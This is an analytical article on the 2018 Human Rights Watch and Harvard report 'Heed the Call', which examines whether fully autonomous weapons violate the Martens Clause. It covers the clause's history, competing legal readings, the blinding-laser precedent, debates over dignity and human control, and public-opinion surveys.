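# "Heed the Call": The 2018 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Report on Autonomous Weapons and the Martens Clause

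## The Martens Clause and the dispute over autonomous weapons, 1899 to July 2018

Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Heed the Call*, a 46-page report on autonomous weapons, in August 2018. The two groups argue that weapons able to select and engage targets without meaningful human control would violate the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to humanity and public conscience. They want states to ban such weapons before anyone fields them.

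The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, consist largely of treaties, and treaties have gaps. In 2018, no treaty had rules specifically about autonomous weapons. Lawyers invoke a provision called the Martens Clause to address such gaps, but they have never agreed on its legal effect.

### The text and its origin

The current version of the Martens Clause dates from 1977, when states adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1949 treaties that protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war. Under Article 1(2), civilians and combatants "remain under the protection and authority of the principles of international ..." in cases that neither the protocol nor any other international agreement covers. These principles derive from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Custom means customary law, the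 unwritten rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. The protocol does not define humanity or public conscience.

The original clause appeared in the preamble of the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. It was meant to apply until states issued "a more complete code of the laws of war", and it covered "populations and belligerents", where the 1977 protocol has civilians and combatants. It also referred to the custom of "civilized nations", a phrase the protocol dropped. *The origins, causes and enduring significance of the Martens Clause*, an admiring Russian account of Martens's career, treats the move from the preamble to an operative article as more important than the changes in wording, because it strengthened the clause's legal status. In 1987 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that acts as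 guardian of humanitarian law, gave two reasons for repeating the clause in the protocol. The first was that no code is ever complete, so nobody should assume that whatever the treaties fail to prohibit is allowed. The second was that the principles should continue to apply as new situations and technology arise.

Fyodor Fyodorovich Martens, a Russian diplomat and law professor, drafted the clause to break a deadlock over military occupation, not to address technology. Delegates at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference disagreed about the powers of occupying armies, especially over how they could treat civilians who took up arms against them. According to Ticehurst's *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict*, the large military powers wanted to treat these civilians as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom an army could execute, while smaller states wanted them to count as lawful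 combatants. The same dispute had already undermined a conference in Brussels in 1874. Martens read out a declaration that left the question open and placed everyone the regulations did not cover under the general principles of international law. Belgium then voted for articles it had been resisting.

According to Distefano and Henry, in *Final Provisions, Including the Martens Clause (1949 Geneva Conventions)*, the clause meant in practice that occupiers could no longer summarily execute *francs-tireurs*. Hayashi (2008), in *The Martens Clause and Military Necessity*, finds no sign that anyone in 1899 meant it to go beyond the status of resisters and two related articles, or designed it as a general counterweight to violence in war.

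In *The enactment of irony* (2014), the legal scholar Rotem Giladi rejects most writers' view of the Martens Clause as a fair compromise that had good effects later. He argues that the words of the clause expressed the opposite of their literal meaning. In his account, Martens's reply to the Belgian objections "was anything but conciliatory". Giladi contends that Martens used talk of humanity to disguise power politics and advanced rules on occupation that suited an expanding Russian empire, so that the great powers got their treaty while conceding only a phrase to the small states.

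Minai, in *The Belgian Martens Clause* (2023), tested the familiar story against the minutes. He divided the record of twelve meetings into 1,721 coded passages and found 30 that stressed humanity and 31 that weighed military necessity. He also notes that Britain, a great power, sided with Belgium, while France and the United States stayed out of the dispute. Britain's position weakens the picture of great powers lined up against small ones. The passage count weakens it much less, because humanitarian language spread evenly through the debates is what one would expect if Giladi is right about the rhetoric.

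States can adopt a provision for reasons its author did not have. They put the clause into the Geneva Conventions in 1949 so that a government leaving those treaties would still have obligations, and into the 1977 protocol for the reasons the ICRC gave. Human Rights Watch finds it in most weapons treaties since 1925, but its count is generous. The preamble of the Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, only calls the use of such weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". The 1899 debate is still good evidence of Martens's own view, and it suggests that he probably did not think of humanity and conscience as separate sources of law.

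### Three readings of its legal force

Lawyers read the Martens Clause in three ways. Which reading they adopt determines whether they think the clause makes a new weapon unlawful when no treaty mentions the weapon but many people find it repugnant.

The most cautious reading of the Martens Clause is that it reminds states that customary law still binds them where treaties are silent. Britain took this position before the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, in the nuclear weapons case of 1996. It conceded that the lack of a treaty ban did not prove that nuclear weapons were lawful, but said the clause "does not, on its own, establish their illegality". On this reading, anyone arguing that the weapons were illegal had to find a customary rule against them. That is a hard test to meet for a technology still in development, because custom grows out of what states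 do, and they have had little chance to act yet.

According to Distefano and Henry, the only generally accepted interpretation of the clause in the Geneva Conventions is that it serves as a reminder that customary law still applies. They call this reading the lowest common denominator. Some state practice also supports it. Staiano (2025), in *Principles of Humanity*, notes that Australia is one of the few countries to list humanity and public conscience among its tests for new weapons, and that in 2018 it specified that it understood the clause narrowly, as preserving customary law.

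But customary law binds states even without the clause. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, dissenting in the 1996 case, found it difficult to see what rule of conduct the clause lays down if it only reminds states of rules that exist outside it. The drafting history of 1949 also weakens the British position. Delegates considered a plainer text that referred only to other obligations under international law, found it unsatisfactory, and adopted Martens's wording instead, which suggests that they meant the extra words to have some effect.

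In a 2000 article, Antonio Cassese, an Italian scholar and international judge, treated humanity and public conscience as guides to interpretation. Where a rule of humanitarian law is open to doubt, he wrote, lawyers should read it so that it is "consonant with general standards of humanity and the demands of public conscience". He also argued, more boldly, that the Martens Clause changes what is needed to establish a customary rule of humanitarian law. Customary law normally requires both widespread practice and a belief among states that the practice is legally binding, known as *opinio juris*. Cassese thought the clause lowers the requirement for practice and gives the belief more weight. A trial chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal took the same view in the *Kupreškić* case in January 2000, and Minai observes that Cassese himself was the judge applying his theory there.

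On this reading, the clause can decide a doubtful case and may help a new customary ban form sooner, but it cannot make a weapon unlawful by itself. Michael Salter, a legal scholar who defends a stronger view, objects that a guide to interpretation is useless when there is no rule to interpret, and that the clause exists for such gaps in the law. The objection is weaker for autonomous weapons because interpreters would have general rules to work with, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and the ban on attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm.

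The third reading makes humanity and public conscience legal standards in their own right. The ICRC adopted it in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, the checks that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to make before it adopts a new weapon. Under the guide, a weapon that existing rules do not cover breaches the clause if it is found to offend in itself against humanity or public conscience, with no need to show a customary rule or find an ambiguous treaty article. Shahabuddeen took the same view in his dissent. To determine the public conscience, he relied on authoritative sources, chiefly UN General Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear war, even though the Assembly had not passed them unanimously.

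This reading is by far the most useful to opponents of a new weapon, but it has the least support among states. Staiano rejects it because governments do not agree on what the clause contains. Distefano and Henry think the clause is more than a reminder, but they still see general agreement that it creates no new formal source of law. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, thought public conscience too vague to be the basis of a separate rule. The ICRC has not been consistent. Paulina Rob writes in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series* (2025) that it left the clause out of its 2005 study of customary law because the clause's content was not sufficiently developed. In an April 2018 paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC acknowledged a debate over whether the clause was a binding yardstick or an ethical guideline.

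One judicial text often cited in this argument is the 1948 judgment of an American military tribunal at Nuremberg that tried officials of the Krupp industrial firm. The tribunal called the clause "much more than a pious declaration" and described it as a legal yardstick for cases that the specific provisions do not cover. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the clause has no legal effect of its own. But the case concerned plunder and forced labor, so the judges did not have to decide whether public conscience alone could make a weapon illegal. Cassese read *Krupp* and similar judgments as support for his interpretive view, while Salter read them as support for the independent standard, so the precedents have probably not settled the matter.

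The other text is the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. In paragraph 78, the Court observed that the clause had proved "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology". Advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons often quote this line. It confirms that humanitarian law applies to new technology, but it does not explain how the clause addresses a new weapon. Ticehurst, who examined the opinion soon afterwards, found little guidance in it. When the Court applied the law to nuclear weapons, it relied on established principles, including the protection of civilians and the ban on unnecessary suffering, and in paragraph 87 it cited the clause as affirming that those principles applied.

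The outcome also gave little support to the view that the clause is an independent standard. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion*, a campaign factsheet, describes the ruling as finding nuclear weapons "generally illegal", but the Court could not conclude whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defense in which a state's survival was at stake. If a majority had believed that the dictates of public conscience alone could outlaw a weapon, nuclear weapons would have been the obvious candidate.

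### The ban on blinding lasers

Past practice better supports a weaker claim about the clause, that it gives states a reason to write new law. The main precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons were in general use.

The ICRC began convening experts on battlefield lasers in 1989. At a roundtable in 1991, its lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that governments could restrict a weapon for policy reasons, and that they should pay particular attention to the criteria in the Martens Clause when doing so. Another participant linked public conscience to what people see as inhumane or "socially unacceptable". The ICRC then took the question to the public with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch remembers these photographs as particularly effective.

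The diplomacy took place within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. At its first review conference, in the autumn of 1995, the UN Development Programme called blinding lasers "abhorrent to the conscience of humanity" and Human Rights Watch called them inhumane. Chile hoped the conference could prevent inhumane technologies from being developed, rather than having to remedy the misery later. On October 13, the parties adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits blinding lasers and entered into force in July 1998.

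The Martens Clause supplied arguments for banning blinding lasers, but the prohibition itself came from a treaty. This history comes from Human Rights Watch, which was one of the campaigners. Even in its account, most speakers used the vocabulary of humanity and conscience without invoking the clause as law. The most explicit statement came from the European Parliament, which declared deliberate blinding contrary to established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. It did so in December 1995, two months after the ban, in a resolution urging states to ratify it. Doswald-Beck's appeal to policy in 1991 also fits this modest role for the clause.

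The precedent of the blinding laser ban may apply only partly to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch concedes in a footnote that blinding lasers are a specific type of weapon, while fully autonomous weapons are a broad class, and adds that this difference makes a ban more pressing. That may be so, but it also makes a ban harder to write. A blinding laser causes one recognizable injury, which campaigners can show in a photograph. Autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon, and it could be used in a missile battery, a drone or a sentry gun. Negotiators would have to agree on how much human control is enough, and "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition.

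### The campaign and the Geneva talks

Scholars had been calling for a ban on autonomous weapons since at least 2004, with little notice. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against them in 2010, and the British organization Article 36 called for an outright ban in April 2012. That November, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published "Losing Humanity", a 50-page report on the danger to civilians from weapons that lack the human qualities that can restrain killing.

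The same day, Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studies such campaigns, called this a watershed on the blog Duck of Minerva. Her research had found that the involvement of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC mattered more than any other factor in whether a weapons campaign became prominent. She also approved of the focus on civilians, which she thought would probably reach lawyers and militaries.

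A reader replied that the focus was a mistake. He argued that machines might one day distinguish civilians from combatants as well as human soldiers do, and that a case built on what robots cannot do would get stuck in disputes about the limits of AI. He noticed that "Losing Humanity" also cited the Martens Clause, and suggested that, for now, this might be the part of existing law on which to base most of the case. Carpenter agreed that the clause most obviously captured public revulsion at the weapons. Human Rights Watch and the clinic took almost six years to publish a report devoted to the clause. Human Rights Watch's leaflet on their work in this area, *Reviewing the Record*, lists seven other titles in between, on subjects including accountability, human rights law and the laser precedent. Bonnie Docherty, who works at both institutions, was the principal author throughout.

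The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, started work in 2013 and pressed governments to take up the issue. Governments did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose preamble contains the Martens Clause. The CCW's parties held three informal meetings of experts, beginning in 2014, and in 2017 moved to formal talks in a Group of Governmental Experts open to all parties. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any party can block a new protocol or even the start of negotiations on one.

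As of July 2018, Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favor of a preemptive ban. About 80 states were expected in Geneva for the next session in August. Any single party could block the start of negotiations there, even against a large majority. So supporters of a ban had to persuade the governments that wanted to keep the option of building these weapons, or take the question to a forum where those governments had no veto.

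## August 2018: the report's legal argument and the replies to it

In *Heed the Call*, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue that the Martens Clause applies to fully autonomous weapons because no treaty specifically covers them. They conclude that states must therefore judge the weapons by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, and that the weapons fail both tests. Lawyers had already published some of the main legal objections in response to *Losing Humanity*, the two groups' 2012 report.

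### Whether the clause applies

Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I protects people "in cases not covered" by the protocol or other agreements. Human Rights Watch takes this to mean cases that treaty law does not specifically address. An army using fully autonomous weapons would still have to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm. But no provision deals specifically with machines that choose their targets without meaningful human control, and the drafters of the Geneva Conventions could not have imagined them.

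Schmitt and Thurnher, both lawyers at the US Naval War College, had rejected this view in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They described the clause as "a failsafe mechanism meant to address lacunae in the law" and saw few such gaps left. The general rules of humanitarian law apply even to weapons invented after states adopted those rules. Treaties on incendiary weapons, air-delivered mines and cluster munitions also limit what their parties may mount on an autonomous platform. Schmitt and Thurnher thought it exceptionally unlikely that a future weapon would comply with all this law and still be unlawful under the clause.

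Human Rights Watch answers Schmitt and Thurnher in footnote 23, where it says that the treaties on mines, cluster munitions and incendiary weapons contain no specific law on fully autonomous weapons. That is true, but it answers the easier point. Schmitt and Thurnher relied mainly on the general rules, and Human Rights Watch assumes without argument that general rules do not cover these weapons in the relevant sense.

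The word "specifically" does not appear in Article 1(2). Human Rights Watch quotes the 1948 *Krupp* judgment, which refers to "specific provisions" that do not cover "specific cases", but a tribunal's paraphrase of an older version of the clause cannot settle what the 1977 text means. Treaties also do not mention most weapons by name, so if a weapon were covered only when a treaty mentioned it specifically, every new rifle or missile would be an uncovered case. But if general rules were enough to cover a weapon, the clause could hardly ever apply to weapons in a war that Protocol I governs, even though the ICRC gave new technology as a reason for repeating the clause in that treaty.

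The existing rules determine whom an army may attack and when civilian harm is excessive, but they do not expressly require a human to make the decision. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, treat this as a possible gap. They assume that machines could obey the rules on distinction and proportionality, and suggest that lawyers might still use the Martens Clause to argue for human control. But the law may permit what it does not mention. They quote the International Court of Justice's 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, which found no rule that makes a weapon's legality depend on specific authorization.

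Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, calls the clause inapplicable in a heading, but in the text she finds only "some question" about whether it applies, given how much humanitarian law, human rights law and other law already governs these weapons. Her more original objection is that armed forces already had autonomous weapons, and she saw no one condemning them as offensive to humanity or public conscience. She defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can independently select and engage targets, using information it gathers and constraints that people have programmed in advance. This includes Israel's Harpy, Britain's Brimstone missile and the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. She concluded from the lack of condemnation that autonomous weapons as a class are not inherently unlawful.

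Human Rights Watch says that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet, so the two sides are partly talking about different things. Crootof defines autonomous weapons by what a machine can do, while the campaigners define them by how much control people keep. She attributes the Harpy's lawful use to the short time between launch and attack, which lets a commander judge the likely civilian harm beforehand. A campaigner could reasonably call that meaningful human control. Crootof also thought that in 2015 nobody could lawfully send autonomous weapons on long missions or into unknown surroundings, because a commander could not make that judgment. Her examples are therefore weak support for the weapons that worry Human Rights Watch most.

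If the gap in the law concerns who makes the decision, the Martens Clause has a narrower role than Human Rights Watch suggests. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, pointed out that if autonomous weapons could not meet the legal standards, customary law would already make them unlawful. A prediction that they will kill too many civilians is therefore an argument under existing rules and does not require the clause.

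### The legal force the argument needs

Human Rights Watch does not adopt any of the three readings of the clause. It criticizes the narrowest, which treats the clause as a reminder of customary law, for making the words about humanity and public conscience redundant. It cites a 1934 opinion by the international judge Dionisio Anzilotti, who warned against lightly assuming that legal texts contain superfluous words. It then argues, in terms it hopes most lawyers can accept, that the clause "at a minimum" gives states factors to consider when they assess new weapons and legally requires a moral assessment where there is no specific law.

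A duty to consider the principles of humanity is procedural. A government could fulfill it by studying the weapons, even if it then decided that the military benefits outweighed the moral concerns and built them. But Human Rights Watch concludes that the weapons would "violate the principles of humanity on all fronts" and that states should ban them to comply with the clause. That conclusion depends on treating the principles as binding standards in their own right, a reading that remains disputed.

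Antonio Cassese's view of the clause as a guide to interpretation would partly support the report's argument. Lawyers judge proportionality by what a reasonable military commander would have done, and they could invoke the clause's principles of humanity to insist that the commander be human. The weapons would then breach the proportionality rule, and the clause would help explain why. Human Rights Watch does not develop this argument, though it stresses that reasonableness involves ethical as well as legal judgment, which could support it.

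The United States had already taken a narrow view of the clause at the Geneva meeting of April 2015, where it did not accept that the clause by itself prohibits any particular weapon. According to Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), the German chair had invited a speaker to address there whether weapons that kill without human intervention violate the right to life or the Martens Clause. In a 2020 submission to the Group of Governmental Experts, quoted by Shany and Shereshevsky, the United States said that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". A government with these views can agree that a weapon is inhumane and still deny that the clause makes it illegal.

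Shany and Shereshevsky also warn that states may ignore new duties that lawyers derive from general principles. In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, the ICRC argued from humanity and military necessity that armed forces must use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. Important states and commentators largely rejected the idea. Shany and Shereshevsky think a requirement of human control would have a better legal basis, but doubt that states will agree on it while people still dispute whether autonomous weapons would reduce suffering.

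Human Rights Watch also argues, more modestly, that where a weapon raises concerns about humanity or conscience, a new treaty can remove doubts about its legality. This argument works on any reading of the Martens Clause. The ICRC took a similar position in its April 2018 paper on ethics and autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch quotes. It said that such concerns had driven the development of weapons law and triggered negotiations on particular treaties. The history of blinding lasers supports this. But if the clause is only a reason to make new law, a state that refuses to negotiate has not violated it.

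### Compassion, judgment and the human soldier

Human Rights Watch says the principles of humanity require humane treatment and respect for human life and dignity. Humane treatment depends on compassion, which the ICRC calls a "stirring of the soul", and on legal and ethical judgment. Compassion gives people a motive to limit harm, and judgment helps them work out how. A machine has no such motive because it feels nothing. It would also act on "pre-programmed algorithms", which Human Rights Watch says do not work well in complex and unpredictable situations.

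The report also says that most people have an innate resistance to killing, which can protect life beyond what the law demands. The evidence for this is thin, because Human Rights Watch relies mainly on *On Killing*, a book by the retired US Army Ranger Dave Grossman, who wrote that soldiers will often die before they can overcome this resistance. The book's subtitle refers to "learning to kill", which suggests that training can weaken the resistance.

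The report's argument about programming is dated. Human Rights Watch reasons that nobody could write instructions in advance for every situation a weapon might face. It cites the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who had reviewed attempts to program ethics into robots and found that they worked only in constrained environments. The argument is much weaker for systems that learn from data, because they do not need a separate rule for each situation. A trained system might still be unreliable in combat, and testing can help determine whether it is.

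Heller (2023), a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argued that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imagined soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he intends. Psychological research instead describes people whose judgment suffers from bias, fear and physical limits, especially in combat. Heller expects that machines will eventually comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers do.

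Schmitt had given two examples of the problem. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

Human Rights Watch concedes that a weapon that feels no anger or fear has "some advantages". But it does not weigh the people such a weapon might save against those a compassionate soldier might spare, so it has not shown that taking humans out of the decision would make war less humane overall.

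Heller was criticizing a general line of argument, not *Heed the Call*. Schwarz and Renic, who replied to him in the online edition of the *Harvard National Security Journal*, do not mention the report either. They deny that critics of autonomous weapons think soldiers are mostly good. In their view, humanitarian law was made for flawed human beings, and it matters that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or the horror of a violent death.

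Schwarz and Renic also object to Heller's evidence about machines. One of his figures, an object-recognition accuracy of 94.78 percent, came from a technology company's own material. Another, of nearly 95 percent, came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. They argue that small differences between the training data and the battlefield could substantially change what a weapon does. This is a stronger technical objection than the one about pre-programmed rules.

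Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that companies' claims deserve suspicion, but points out that armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either, or expose them to a realistic fear of death. He would allow a state to use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. He thinks weapons could meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities this might take decades or never happen. He says he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if his prediction is wrong.

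Heller also disputes how much human judgment the law requires. Many of its rules depend on things a soldier can see, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns. His argument is convincing for surrender but less so for proportionality, which requires a commander to weigh military gain against civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch relies heavily on that rule. Still, if performance is what matters, the case against autonomous weapons will vary with the weapon and where it is used, so a rule against all fully autonomous weapons needs a reason that would hold even if they performed well.

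### Whether a weapon can be an "actor"

In footnote 54, Human Rights Watch defines an "actor" as an agent charged with making moral decisions. It counts human beings and fully autonomous weapons as actors, and says that the Martens Clause requires all actors to comply with the principles of humanity.

Much depends on this footnote, because if the weapon itself has to be humane, its lack of feeling is enough to put it in breach. But Article 1(2) places civilians and combatants under the protection of certain principles, which states and the people who fight for them must respect. It imposes no duties on weapons. An artillery shell has no compassion either, so lawyers ask whether the people who fired it acted lawfully. The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, which calls the same weapons "inanimate objects" that cannot understand what killing means.

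Schmitt and Thurnher had argued that humans are never really out of the loop, because people program the weapon and decide when to launch it. Heller likewise objects to describing machines as deciding to kill. Schwarz and Renic reply that critics object to the machine taking over a role that used to depend on human judgment, and that they can do so without believing that machines make decisions as people do. This objection would give Human Rights Watch a better argument than footnote 54 does, because it puts the duty on the state. A state could fail to treat people humanely by organizing an attack so that nobody considers, at the time, whether to kill them.

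### Dignity and the freedom not to kill

Heyns (2017), a South African lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, distinguished whether autonomous weapons can target properly from whether machines should hold the power of life and death at all. The dignity argument in *Heed the Call* concerns the second question. Human Rights Watch argues that anyone who takes a life must understand its value, and that a machine reduces the person to an object because it cannot. The ICRC also said in an April 2018 paper that it matters "not just if a person is killed or injured but how", including how the decision is made. Heyns had told the 2016 Geneva meeting that the people targeted become "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons".

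Better sensors would not answer this objection. Rosert and Sauer (2019) therefore argued in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that opponents should emphasize it over the danger to civilians. A case based on civilian harm is vulnerable to "technological fixes" and implies that machines may kill combatants as long as no civilians are hurt.

Human Rights Watch says that a killing undermines dignity if the killer does not take the worth of the individual victim into account, but ordinary warfare often fails this test too. Gunners who shell a distant position, for example, rarely know who is there. Sharkey (2018), whose earlier work the report cites, concluded that autonomous weapons can offend dignity but are not unique in doing so, and advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, adds that dignity is a contested concept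 and hard to apply, and that supporters of a ban have struggled to identify what sets these weapons apart.

Schwarz and Renic try to identify it in their response to Heller's example of "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. They argue that such soldiers still understand what it means to kill a human being. A machine does not, but this difference is in the shooter's mind, and it is not obvious how it helps the person who dies.

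Heller also objects that a rule based on dignity would forbid autonomous weapons even where they would kill fewer civilians. Human Rights Watch says the weapons would fail to respect dignity even if they adequately protected life, but it does not discuss how many lives a state should be willing to lose for that principle.

Shany and Shereshevsky offer a version of the argument that deals with some of these problems. They accept that machines might follow the law better than people, but note that the law permits soldiers to attack enemy combatants without obliging them to attack every lawful target. Their main example is George Orwell's account, retold by the philosopher Michael Walzer, of a half-dressed enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. A machine built to attack every lawful target would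 have fired. They argue that the freedom to hold back, even on a whim, is part of human dignity and gives the person in danger some hope of surviving.

This argument does not require soldiers to be especially kind, so Heller's evidence about their flaws weakens it less. Heller rejects such appeals to mercy because he thinks sparing lawful targets has unintended consequences that tend to make war less humane. The man Orwell spared might have killed someone the next day, but commanders already accept that risk whenever they choose to use less force than the law allows.

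Shany and Shereshevsky claim less than Human Rights Watch does. They concede that a large reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that engineers might one day build restraint into the weapons. They also find it difficult to say that existing law prohibits autonomous weapons, and see more support for a human-control requirement in human rights law than in humanitarian law. Their argument is about killing people, so it does not apply to a ship's gun that only shoots down missiles.

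## The report's evidence of public conscience, its case for a ban, and later surveys

A claim about public conscience needs evidence of what people believe, whereas philosophers can argue about compassion and dignity without it. Human Rights Watch defines the dictates of public conscience as "shared moral guidelines" that shape what states and individuals do. It follows Theodor Meron, an authority on humanitarian law, in looking for these guidelines in the opinions of both the public and governments. Meron thought consulting both would help guard against immoral views held by either.

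Human Rights Watch takes a stricter idea of conscience from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who also gave feedback on the report. For Asaro, conscience means feeling compelled by a specific moral duty, or believing in one, so a mere preference does not qualify. Human Rights Watch accepts that polls alone are not enough, because the wording of a question affects the answers and respondents may not have thought about morality. It gives more weight to experts, who have often considered the subject at length.

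### The four surveys

Charli Carpenter conducted the oldest of the four surveys to check Human Rights Watch's claim of public shock. She noted in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* that the group had cited only anecdotal evidence. In 2013 she surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov. Fifty-five percent opposed the "trend toward using" completely autonomous weapons, and 39 percent of all respondents opposed it strongly. Opposition was about equal across genders, ages and political views, and 53 percent supported a campaign for a ban.

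Human Rights Watch also stresses that 73 percent of active-duty troops in the survey were opposed. Such troops make up well under 1 percent of American adults, so a representative sample of 1,000 probably included very few. The broader pattern is a little more reliable, since *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) reported that veterans and people with family in the military were also more strongly opposed than the general public.

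In 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative surveyed more than 1,000 people from 54 countries and found that 56 percent opposed developing and using the weapons. The sample averaged about 20 people per country, too few to represent any of them. Ipsos ran a much larger survey in 2017, with 11,500 respondents in 25 countries, and also found 56 percent opposed. Its question mentioned a UN review of the weapons' strategic, legal and moral implications, which may have prompted some respondents to see a moral problem. The most recent survey, published in July 2018, found that 60 percent of about 1,000 Belgians wanted Belgium to support international efforts toward a ban, while 23 percent did not.

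Opinion varied widely among the countries in the Ipsos average. Human Rights Watch reports in a footnote that 60 percent of Indian respondents and 47 percent of Chinese respondents favored using the weapons. India and China together have more than a third of the world's population, so a majority across the 25 countries may not be a majority of humanity.

The footnote also shows that the public and governments can disagree. Russians were the most opposed, at 69 percent, yet Russia was not among the 26 governments that supported a ban. China was on that list, but it supported only a ban on use. Human Rights Watch does not explain which opinion should prevail in such cases.

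Between 34 and 56 percent of respondents to the 2015 survey opposed the weapons for reasons that count as conscience, so they may not be a majority. In total, 56 percent opposed the weapons. The 34 percent who did so because "humans should always be the one to make life/death decisions" clearly meet Asaro's definition. The other 22 percent had different reasons, such as unreliability, the risk of proliferation or the lack of accountability. Someone who worries about accountability may well have a moral objection, but someone who worries only about malfunctions might accept the weapons after successful tests.

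### Letters and pledges

By 2018, experts and other public figures had issued many statements about autonomous weapons. In 2014, more than 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners and more than 160 religious leaders called for a ban in separate appeals, and Archbishop Desmond Tutu signed both. By June 2018, over 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed a 2015 open letter that also called for a ban. In 2017, the heads of 116 technology companies asked the parties to the CCW to act. In July 2018, thousands of researchers and others pledged not to help develop lethal autonomous weapons.

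Not all of these statements are mainly moral. The religious leaders called the weapons "an affront to human dignity", but the 2015 letter warned mostly of an arms race. A 2013 appeal by more than 270 experts emphasized the lack of scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately. Such evidence might emerge as robots improve.

The letters also leave out experts who disagreed or had no opinion, so they cannot show what most experts think. Some of the signatories were already campaigners. Two organizations that signed the Nobel laureates' letter sat on the steering committee of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and one of them had helped to organize the letter. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, counts the campaign's 75 member organizations as further evidence of public conscience. It also urges governments to speak against the weapons "in order further to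 develop the existing public conscience". Trying to change people's minds is legitimate, but it means that Human Rights Watch was partly measuring the results of its own work.

### Opinion and deliberation

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had examined both kinds of evidence in 2017 on a blog run by the ICRC. He thought the relevant public was the whole world, and that nobody knew how to measure its majority opinion reliably. He also doubted that enough people understood these mostly hypothetical weapons for their answers to carry much moral weight. He added that a law based on polls might have no settled content, because opinion can change quickly.

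Sparrow worried that experts would be too favorable to new weapons, because people with a claim to expertise on them tend to be citizens of the powerful countries developing them, and many are close to the military. Human Rights Watch does not consider this problem. The experts in *Heed the Call* are nearly all opponents of autonomous weapons, so their bias is probably against the weapons.

Sparrow's solution was to distinguish "the conscience of the public", which is only a sum of opinions, from "the public conscience", which is what people conclude after open and inclusive debate. People who want to persuade others have to give reasons, and he thought this draws them away from narrow self-interest. On this view, an open letter's arguments, and how well they survive criticism, matter much more than the number of signatures.

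Asaro would similarly look for public conscience in the forums where states and individuals try to express it. But Human Rights Watch mostly collects statements from one side of a then-ongoing debate. Sparrow did not claim that the debate had already led to a condemnation of autonomous weapons. He also gave no test for when deliberation is finished, so a government on the losing side could always say that it is not.

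This uncertainty matters most if the Martens Clause can outlaw a weapon by itself. Tyler Evans warned of the risk in such a broad reading in the *Hofstra Law Review* in 2013. One danger is that a weapon could be lawful when an army buys it and become unlawful when public opinion changes, without any government having agreed to a new rule. An unlawful weapon could also become lawful if people came to accept it.

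### How framing and effectiveness change the answers

Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, describes an experiment on how firm the opposition was. He asked some Americans about autonomous weapons without any context. He told others that the weapons would protect US troops, or that they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. He concluded that it was "too early" to say that public opposition meant the weapons violated the Martens Clause.

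Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She pointed out that even in Horowitz's data, 48 percent of people given no context opposed the weapons and 38 percent supported them. She thought he had tested only considerations that favor the weapons and left out civilian deaths and machines going out of control. More fundamentally, she argued that he had measured when people will set their conscience aside. A person who accepts torture after hearing about a ticking bomb may still believe it is wrong.

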